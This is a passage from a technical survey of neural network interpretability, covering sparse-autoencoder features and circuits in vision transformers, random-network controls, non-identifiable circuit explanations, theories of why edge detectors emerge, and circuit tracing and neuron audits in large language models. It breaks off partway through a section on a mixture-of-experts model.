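*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders for every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images). The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features easier to interpret than neurons in blind tests. Neurons were probably a weak baseline, because individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some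 responded to things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

The networks also have curve detectors, each responding most strongly to one angle, that together cover all angles. The researchers traced one such feature back through the layers. Colour-contrast features contributed to a line detector, lines contributed to a curve detector, and lines and curves contributed to a detector for the upper half of a round shape. The hand-read curve circuit follows the same order in a network with a very different design. This makes it more likely that many image networks build curves in these stages.

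The transformer chain explains less than the InceptionV1 circuit does, however. The researchers estimated how much an earlier feature u affects a result m through a later feature d by multiplying three numbers:

```
(change in m per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − typical value of u)
```

If m rises by 2 for each unit of d, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and u is 3 instead of its usual 1, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. To keep the circuits small, the researchers combined these effects over all patches. This discards the positions of the lines, which are all that distinguish a curve from scattered short lines. The transformer chain therefore shows only that lines matter, whereas InceptionV1's weights show how the lines are arranged. The researchers also acknowledge that their method does not explain what the attention heads and MLP blocks do.

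To measure how much of a network's behaviour a circuit reproduces, the researchers calculated its faithfulness:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(whole network) − m(empty circuit))
```

Here m is the score for the correct category compared with the average score for all categories. If the whole network scores 10, an empty circuit 2 and the proposed circuit 9, its faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The researchers averaged this over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 photographs.

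| Parts of the circuit | Labelled-image network | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons chosen by influence | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features chosen by influence | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features therefore give a much shorter account of a decision than neurons do. But the autoencoders don't reproduce the activations exactly, and the difference between **x** and **x′**, called the error term, has no interpretation. The researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and they allowed error terms in circuits. For example, an earlier layer's error term contributes to the circuit for a feature that detects the left side of an object, so part of the explanation is whatever that layer's features failed to capture.

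### Circuits made of whole blocks

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, avoided the error term by building circuits from the transformer's own attention heads and MLP blocks. Their method looks for the connections that a network needs to recognise one category, such as zebras:

1. Take 128 photographs that the network correctly classifies as zebras, and pair each with a copy in which software has painted out the zebra and filled in the background.
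2. Choose a connection between two blocks, and replace what it carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy.
3. If the network's preference for "zebra" barely changes, leave the connection out of the circuit. Otherwise restore it. Then move on to the next connection.

Because the background stays the same in both pictures, connections that carry only information about grass or sky tend to drop out. In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the chosen category. These circuits were about ten times smaller than equally accurate ones from the best competing method. Similar categories also had similar circuits. The circuit for one corgi breed overlapped far more with the circuit for another corgi breed than with the one for a revolver.

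The accuracy figure covers only images of the chosen category, so it would not reveal whether a circuit also classified horses as zebras. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for two categories could be combined to tell the two apart without further training, which is some evidence against this problem.

This work shows the route that information takes through the network. It doesn't show what the information is or what each block does with it, and a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons. This kind of circuit identifies which components to keep, but doesn't explain them well enough for someone to build one.

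### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 unrelated places each have a 5% chance of looking significant, about 50 will.

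*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this episode to describe a problem with explanations of neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a convincing learned mechanism in one has produced a false result. The paper collects such results for nearly every kind of method. Maps that highlight the pixels behind a decision can still look plausible after researchers randomise the weights. Simple classifiers, called probes, can predict properties of the input from the activations of untrained networks. Even some methods that intervene on activations can match a random network to an algorithm it never learned.

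Heap and colleagues applied the test to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights, then scored the features automatically. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages had activated the feature.

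For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between the versions was larger in the smaller models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations were also similar for trained and random versions in many cases. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the scoring could detect complete nonsense.

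A random network can have interpretable features because its input is already structured. The same word always enters as the same list of numbers, so some feature can stand for that word. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and both are easy to describe. Random weights need not destroy this structure. If the input is a sparse combination **x** = D**z**, multiplying it by a random table W gives

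```
W x = (W D) z
```

The sparse list **z** stays the same even though the directions have changed. In experiments, the outputs of small random networks with ReLUs were at least as easy to describe with a few features as the input word vectors.

Training changes the features, although the usual score doesn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features were becoming more abstract. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words.

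*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making this comparison routine. Researchers would apply the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and calculate

```
p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)
```

If three of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 versions, p can be as low as 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

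The paper reports this test for BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could identify positive film reviews much more accurately than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random versions. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves.

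### 85 circuits for one small network

Even for a trained network, several explanations can contradict one another and still pass every check. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can fit only one value of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of networks are identifiable.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer for every input with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 complete sets of labels that worked, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

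One neuron can have two labels because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation depends on its two inputs as follows:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.25 | "On" above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 | On | Off |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | On | On |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one. The choice of threshold affects the labels of every later neuron, so the number of possible labelings multiplies.

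Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching the network for neurons that might carry out their steps. To test a match, they copied the value of a step from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the two answers changed in the same way. This test is stricter than ablation, but 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed it perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

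The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The last few layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the variety, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. A network with only four possible combinations of inputs also provides few ways to test an explanation, whereas photographs would rule out many more labels. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish should show why. The problem is less likely to affect the curve circuit in InceptionV1, because Olah's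 team worked out what the weights compute instead of searching for any part of the network that gives the right output.

Better experiments can sometimes eliminate rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. But if researchers force A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 eliminates the circuit with only A in the same way. Researchers can easily choose these experiments because the wiring is known, but in a large network they would have to discover which experiments distinguish the candidate circuits.

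### Different features on a second run

According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders with the same design and training data but different random starting weights often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, and rare ones vary the most.

A larger autoencoder, which gives a longer list of features, may divide one feature into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, which is called absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. Someone who relied on the general feature's name would then be wrong about when it responds. Gorton's general boundary feature could similarly fail to respond where the boundary has fur.

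The circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found also varied when they used different images of the same category. Of the connections that appeared in at least one of two circuits, 60 to 80% appeared in both, so two circuits of equal size would share about 75 to 89% of their connections. The researchers attribute the differences to real redundancy in the network, and suggest that the proper result is a range of plausible circuits. This interpretation is reasonable, because a method that removes connections one at a time would keep only one of two redundant copies, and small differences between images could determine which.

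### Controls and causal tests

Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof that the features came from learning, but they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail. A random network carries the structure of its input, so an autoencoder that finds single-word features in one may be describing it correctly. They also mention earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

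Causal tests can provide some of the missing evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the network's behaviour, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the effects are limited to that concept. Some of the vision studies include such tests. In the transformer circuits made of features, removing a circuit's features from one layer weakened its features in later layers by about 54% on average, compared with 31 to 36% for randomly chosen circuits. The links between layers are therefore partly real, but almost half of the later activity remains after the earlier features are removed.

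The same researchers found that a network recognised freight cars partly by graffiti. When they switched off such misleading features for seven categories, the network became better at distinguishing the real objects from pictures that contained only the misleading cue, and its overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

Żukowska and colleagues used circuits to protect a version of CLIP from a trick in which someone writes the name of the wrong object on a picture. They suppressed the activity associated with the writing along the relevant circuit. This cut the trick's success rate with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection, so the experiment has both a causal test and a control.

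For purposes like these, it may not matter that other circuits would have worked as well. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. But someone who wants to know how a network computes a curve needs to rule out explanations that involve different steps, and being able to control the output isn't enough to do that.

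A random network would also be a useful control for the transformer's curve detectors. An untrained transformer might have features for colour contrast, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are already structured. There is less reason to expect it to have curve features that each prefer one angle and together cover the full circle. Testing it with the same drawn curves would show how much of the chain from contrast to lines to curves comes from training.

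## Theories of why training produces edge detectors

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that training produced a feature, such as an edge filter, and the filter's weights explain how it works. Neither explains why training so often produces edge filters, even though nothing in training specifies edges.

Very different systems develop similar filters. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from networks trained to classify photographs, to describe images compactly and to predict what comes next, and from the visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice. An explanation that depends on one training goal would not cover most of these cases.

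Training does not always produce edge detectors. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared an untrained network with networks trained by four learning rules on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels square. In all of them, the first-layer filters looked like patches of opposing colours rather than oriented stripes. Filters from ordinary training averaged 1.99 on a score for resemblance to Gabor filters, and random filters averaged 1.73, with a large overlap between the two. Training apparently did little to shape these filters, so a good theory should also predict when edge detectors fail to form.

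### Short descriptions of natural images

The oldest theory is that edge filters suit the statistics of photographs. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow called edges "suspicious coincidences" because many pixels along a line change brightness together. He proposed that the visual cortex removes this redundancy by making its detectors as independent as possible.

Olshausen and Field tested a related idea in 1996. They assumed that a small patch of a photograph is a sum of patterns from a long list, and that any one patch needs only a few of them. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), they describe a search for the patterns φᵢ and the amounts aᵢ that minimise

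```
E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ / σᵢ)
```

The first part measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises descriptions that use many patterns, as in sparse autoencoders, which came later. I is the patch, and σᵢ measures how much aᵢ typically varies. One choice for S is log(1 + x²). If σᵢ is 1, the amounts (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same sum of squares, but the penalty is 3.3 for the first pair and 5.1 for the second. The penalty therefore favours putting all the activity into one pattern.

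The main experiment in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. The program started with 192 random patterns and processed about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, it found the best amount of each pattern, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce E.

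Nearly all the patterns became short stripes or edges, each at one angle and in one part of the patch. Together they covered all positions and angles and a range of sizes. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex but were less elongated. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the cells' receptive fields were about twice as long as they were wide.

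Olshausen and Field also ran the method on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images built from a few bright pixels, and gratings from images built from a few wide gratings. The edges it learned in the main experiment therefore came from the photographs.

### Why principal components are not enough

Principal component analysis is a simpler way to find patterns in data. Applied to small patches of photographs, it finds the direction in which the patches vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The resulting patterns are waves that extend across the whole patch rather than localized edges.

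Principal components of photographs spread over the whole image patch because they depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations depend mainly on how far apart two pixels are and in which direction, not on where in the patch they lie, so no position is favored.

Pairwise correlations also miss the structure that makes an edge. Consider two artificial sets of four-pixel images:

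| Set | Each image | Variance of each pixel | Average product of two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | One random pixel is 2 or −2, and the rest are 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | Every pixel is independently 1 or −1 | 1 | 0 |

Principal component analysis can't distinguish these two sets of images, even though only one contains isolated spots. A sparse code for the spots would have one pattern for each pixel, so that each image needs only one pattern.

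Photographs have the same problem on a larger scale. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many sizes that line up at one place. Pairwise correlations record how strong each wave is but not whether the waves line up. Olshausen and Field note that scrambling the alignment turns a photograph into noise but leaves its principal components looking the same. They also generated new pictures to match the statistics of a picture of squiggly lines. The lines were lost when the new pictures matched the statistics of pixel pairs, but were recovered when they matched the statistics of three-by-three pixel blocks.

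Bell and Sejnowski (1997) found similar filters in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, using a goal closer to Barlow's. They looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output tells you nothing about the others. Independence is stricter than zero correlation. In the set of spots above, the pixels are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one pixel is bright, the other three must be 0.

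They used 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, and compared three sets of 144 filters. Within each set, the filters' outputs are uncorrelated. Kurtosis measures how often an output is either close to zero or very large, and it is 0 for a bell curve.

| Method | Extra requirement | Resulting filters | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Filters at right angles to one another | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
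| Symmetrical whitening | A symmetrical table of weights | Single pixels with an opposing surround | 4.5 |
| Independent components | Outputs as independent as possible | Mostly localized edges | 10.04 |

Edge detectors come from requiring the filters' outputs to be statistically independent, since removing correlations alone doesn't determine the filters. The details depend on how researchers prepare the images. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very fine, unlike those of the cortex, but their method produced filters of several sizes when applied to photographs Olshausen had prepared.

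### A classifier has a different goal

These models learn to describe images, but InceptionV1 is trained to name what is in them, and it isn't rewarded for reconstructing the picture, using few neurons or making those neurons independent. The statistical theory therefore explains why edges are a good code for photographs, but not why training on labels should find that code.

Two studies partly close this gap. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) describes small supervised networks in which every neuron could use the whole input, but learned to rely mainly on a small region when the inputs contained sharp local structure. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced each class of inputs with random ones that had the same pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. The statistics that principal components don't capture therefore matter in supervised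 learning too, even without a penalty for activity.

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives equations for how a single neuron's weights change during such training, and finds that their predictions extend to networks with many neurons. Both studies explain why a filter covers a small region, but not why an edge filter also responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle.

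### Measuring which pixels matter to the output

A more general theory of supervised learning starts from how sensitive a trained network's output is to each input. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use a table called the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

```
AGOP = (1/n) Σₚ ∇f(xₚ) ∇f(xₚ)ᵀ
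```

The gradient ∇f(xₚ) lists how much the output f would change with a small change to each pixel of training image xₚ. Multiplying this list by itself gives a table with one entry for each pair of pixels, and the AGOP averages the tables over n images. The researchers propose that training makes

```
WᵀW ∝ AGOP
```

where W holds the layer's weights, one row per neuron. Later work often raises the AGOP to a power. They call this proposal the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at a formula.

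A network with two pixels and two neurons shows how this can pick out an edge. Suppose that the output is

```
f = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = |x₂ − x₁|
```

which is the sum that InceptionV1's complex Gabors use to ignore which side is brighter. The gradient is (−1, 1) when the right pixel is brighter and (1, −1) when the left one is. If both cases are equally common, the gradients average to zero, but their outer products are identical:

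```
 1  −1
−1   1
```

The negative entries mean that the two pixels affect the output in opposite directions. Brightening both pixels equally changes nothing, while brightening one and darkening the other has the largest effect. The table therefore picks out the difference between the pixels, which is the simplest edge filter. For this network, WᵀW is exactly twice the AGOP, as the ansatz requires.

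For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles and neckties, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the two tables in the first layer. Across 121 other classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. Shortcuts were also visible in the table. A network trained to detect lipstick relied on the eyes, and replacing the eyes lowered its accuracy by 27 percentage points, while replacing the lips lowered it by less than four. The theory therefore predicts edge filters only where differences across an edge affect the answer.

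*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, extends the evidence to language models and other network designs. Co-author Mikhail Belkin said in UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what to focus on.

### Edge filters without a neural network

In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) adapted the ansatz to filters by calculating the gradient for each patch and adding up the tables. The correlation between this sum and WᵀW was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13. It was lower in the untrained ResNets they tested, so training contributes to the match.

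But some agreement is unavoidable, because the output can depend on a patch only through the layer's weights. The AGOP therefore always has the form WᵀCW, where C describes how the output depends on the layer's neurons. If every neuron gives a pixel zero weight, that pixel's entries are zero in both tables. So a high correlation in a trained network doesn't show that the AGOP caused the weights.

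The better evidence comes from a kernel machine, a predictor that compares a new image with the training images and combines their labels according to similarity. Beaglehole and colleagues repeated three steps:

1. Fit the predictor with a measure of similarity between patches.
2. Calculate the predictor's AGOP for those patches.
3. Use the AGOP to give more weight to the pixel differences that matter most, then fit the predictor again.

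The predictor was trained on photographs of house numbers. The main directions in the resulting table resembled edge detectors at various angles, and they also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. Since the predictor had no trained filters to copy, the edge detectors must have come from the task, the images and this procedure.

The procedure can find edges, but learning these features doesn't always improve accuracy much. It raised accuracy on house numbers from 81.4% to 85.0%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 67.7% to 68.0%, and it didn't raise accuracy on CIFAR-100. Networks don't normally learn this way, and the proof for convolutional networks covers only the first step of training, starting from weights of zero.

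### Where the proportionality fails

The ansatz has a fuller proof for networks without ReLUs. In the simplest case, L layers each multiply a single number by w, so the output is wᴸx and its gradient is wᴸ. The AGOP is w²ᴸ, while WᵀW for the first layer is w², so

```
WᵀW = AGOP^(1/L)
```

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this relation for linear networks of any depth whose layers start out balanced, which roughly means equally strong. If the layers start unbalanced, the relation still emerges over time with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

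The same paper has a counterexample with ReLUs. Suppose that the correct output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and that each input is positive half the time, independently of the other. Two neurons, one for each input, compute it perfectly:

```
WᵀW =  1  0        AGOP = ¼ ×  2  1
       0  1                    1  2
```

The AGOP has off-diagonal entries because both neurons are active for a quarter of the inputs, and no power of it is proportional to WᵀW. Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and no effect on the output would make the AGOP proportional to WᵀW, so whether the relation holds can depend on unused neurons.

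The example also shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee proportionality. The entries of the two tables have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, because adding the same constant to every entry doesn't affect this measure. Beaglehole and colleagues report Pearson correlations for AlexNet and VGG-13, which are good evidence of similar structure but weaker evidence of strict proportionality.

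Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, found a more dramatic failure. Their network had to learn

```
y = 0.02 x₁x₂ + x₃x₄
```

from data in which almost every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, small changes to x₃ or x₄ alone have no effect, so the AGOP is concentrated on x₁ and x₂. The network still has to get the rare other inputs right, and this requires larger weights for x₃ and x₄. The similarity between the two tables was below 0.068, on a scale where 1 means proportional.

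They offer a replacement that holds exactly wherever training with weight decay has come to rest:

```
WᵀW = −(1 / nλ) Σᵢ gᵢ hᵢᵀ
```

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, gᵢ is how much a small change to each part of that input would change the loss, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so a weight persists only if the training examples push it back up by the same amount. In the example where the ansatz failed, the similarity for this law was 0.994. The law also matched the weights better than the ansatz did in most layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

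The example is contrived, since only about one input in 100,000 came from the wider set. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also show why the two laws usually agree in ordinary settings, and report that their own law fits poorly for most of training. Their law holds for any layer that has stopped changing, so it doesn't by itself predict edges or any other particular feature.

*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives further reasons not to treat alignment as an explanation. In one of its two-neuron examples, weights and sensitivity align exactly, but only because two sources of mismatch cancel. Alignment also doesn't have to improve steadily during training. *Feature Learning as Alignment* notes that the earlier work did not explain where the correlation comes from.

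### Stripes from symmetry

A third theory starts from the changes to an input that should not affect the output. For example, a classifier should give the same answer when a cat in an image shifts slightly. Marchetti and colleagues prove that for certain kinds of network, such a requirement largely determines the weights.

Imagine four pixels in a ring, with two filters that compute x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. Each filter is a coarse wave around the ring, and one is a shifted copy of the other. Add their squares:

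```
(x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₄)²
```

For the image (3, 1, 0, 2), the result is 9 + 1 = 10. Moving every pixel one place around the ring gives (2, 3, 1, 0), and the result is 1 + 9 = 10. The two filters swap values, apart from a sign, so the total stays the same.

Conversely, the theorem shows that if a network's output never changes under a finite group of transformations, such as all the shifts around a ring, and the network meets certain mathematical conditions, then its weights must be waves of this kind, called harmonics. For rotations, the corresponding patterns repeat around a circle. The argument doesn't use the statistics of photographs.

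The theorem also doesn't produce complete edge filters. Its waves extend around the whole ring, while a Gabor filter fades out after a few stripes. Marchetti and colleagues describe Gabor filters as localized versions of these waves, but the theorem doesn't explain what localizes them. Photographs, unlike the ring, don't wrap around at their borders. Convolution also already handles shifts of the whole image, whatever the filters look like. Symmetry is therefore a plausible reason for stripes in general, but it doesn't force InceptionV1 to have them.

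### Which unit gets which angle

At best, these theories predict a family of filters, not the role of each neuron. Independent components can come out in any order. The AGOP leaves even more open, because different filters can have the same WᵀW. Here are two pairs of edge filters for a patch of two by two pixels:

```
First pair:     −1   1      −1  −1
                −1   1       1   1

Second pair:  −1.4   0       0    1.4
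                 0  1.4    −1.4    0
```

The first pair detects vertical and horizontal edges, and the second detects the two diagonals. Apart from rounding, both pairs have the same WᵀW. For example, multiplying each neuron's top-left weight by its bottom-right weight and adding the two products gives −1 − 1 = −2 for the first pair and −2 + 0 = −2 for the second. So even if WᵀW matched the AGOP perfectly, we couldn't tell from the match which angles the neurons detect. The random starting weights presumably help determine the angles, and training the same network several times from different starting weights would show how much the angles vary.

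These theories don't predict which features deeper layers will learn. That gap is more serious than not predicting which particular neuron will detect vertical edges, which hardly matters because exchanging two neurons along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Olshausen and Field left the more complicated responses of later visual areas as a challenge, and Bell and Sejnowski thought that going beyond edges would require nonlinear methods that did not yet exist. The AGOP correlates well with the weights of deep layers, but calculating it there requires a network that has already learned the features, so it can't be used to predict that a network will develop curve detectors or neurons for changes in fine detail. Olah's team predicted the rotated families in a new network from the neurons they had already found in InceptionV1, not from a theory of training.

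## How far the explanations reach in large language models

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of several thousand learned numbers for each token. Unlike the first-layer weights of an image network, which attach to colours at known places, these numbers have no clear meaning to a person, so a language model lacks the one layer that is easy to explain. The rest of the model works much like the vision transformers described earlier, with tokens in place of patches, except that attention heads bring in information only from earlier tokens. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

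Large models are opaque in the sense that nobody can use their weights and activations to explain how they reach their answers well enough to predict what they will do with new text. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

Some of a large language model's internal processing is easier to interpret than the rest. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that models have a privileged set of internal representations that they can put into words and use in flexible reasoning. These sit on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". A method that reads these representations well may reveal little about the automatic processing.

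### Tracing one answer through a substitute model

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is the most detailed attempt to follow a computation through a large model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller commercial models.

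The researchers first train a substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only rewrites activations, a transcoder reads what enters an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the calculation itself. A feature found at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later block:

```
predicted output of block m = D(1→m) z(1) + D(2→m) z(2) + … + D(m→m) z(m)
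```

Here z(k) lists the feature values at layer k, most of them zero, and D(k→m) holds the weights through which those features contribute to block m. Without this arrangement, a feature that stays relevant over ten layers would appear in the results as a chain of ten near-copies.

For Haiku, the transcoder had 30 million features. Swapping it in for all the MLP blocks produces what the researchers call a replacement model. On its own, this is a poor copy. In a smaller research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

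1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier one.
2. Run the replacement with those patterns fixed, and add an error term at each block to make up the difference between the predicted and the real output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Discard features that contribute little, and group related ones by hand.

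The error terms make the corrected replacement's output exactly the same as the original's. Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple, because a feature's contribution to a later feature is then its value multiplied by a weight, as in InceptionV1's curve circuit.

One of the traced prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggests that Haiku mostly reaches its answer, Austin, in two steps rather than by recalling that Dallas and Austin often appear together. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and the two groups together activate features that make "Austin" more likely. A weaker route leads straight from Dallas to Austin.

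The trace describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento, and when given features for British Columbia, it answered Victoria. A model that had only linked Dallas with Austin would not behave like this, so the experiment is good evidence for the intermediate step.

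Lindsey and colleagues write that the traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Understanding the trace took hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The prompts were short and chosen by the researchers, so the success rate could easily be lower for the long documents and programs that people give these models.

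Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out part of what needs explaining. In one of the failures that Ameisen and colleagues show, a passage mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model correctly continues with "Sally". The trace shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain the main step, which is how the attention heads find the right earlier word.

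The error terms are a second gap, as they were for features in vision transformers. The transcoder might also reach the right output by steps that the original model doesn't take, though experiments like the one with California reduce this worry for the steps they test. Finally, each trace covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show on which other prompts the model would use the Texas features, or what else those features do.

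### The return to neurons

A model's own neurons need no substitute and leave no error term, but researchers had largely given up on them in language models after poor results in 2023. Cammarata recalls two of those results. When Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model by hand, the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In a project he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

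Neurons in most current language models are more complicated than InceptionV1's. Each has two lists of incoming weights, **g** and **u**, and its activation is

```
a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)
```

where **x** is the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor works as a gate. If **g** · **x** is 3, the gate's value is about 2.9, and the activation is 5.7 when **u** · **x** is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If **g** · **x** is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size. The neuron then adds a**w** to the residual stream, where **w** is its list of outgoing weights.

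A neuron can therefore push strongly in either of two opposite directions, and the text that triggers one may be unrelated to the text that triggers the other. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately. This is reasonable, but it raises the score because a neuron with one function at each pole counts as two clean poles.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says models with up to trillions of weights gave similar results.

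These figures depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other responses looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that "boat" came next in the text. The software had assessed the neuron using only the preceding text. Imperfect tools can therefore make neurons look messier than they are, though someone looking for hidden connections is also likely to find some that mean nothing. The audit also defined "one job" far more loosely than the 2023 studies did and used better tools on newer models, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure a change in the networks alone.

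### Removing nine activations in ten

Tigges and colleagues used a stricter procedure on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

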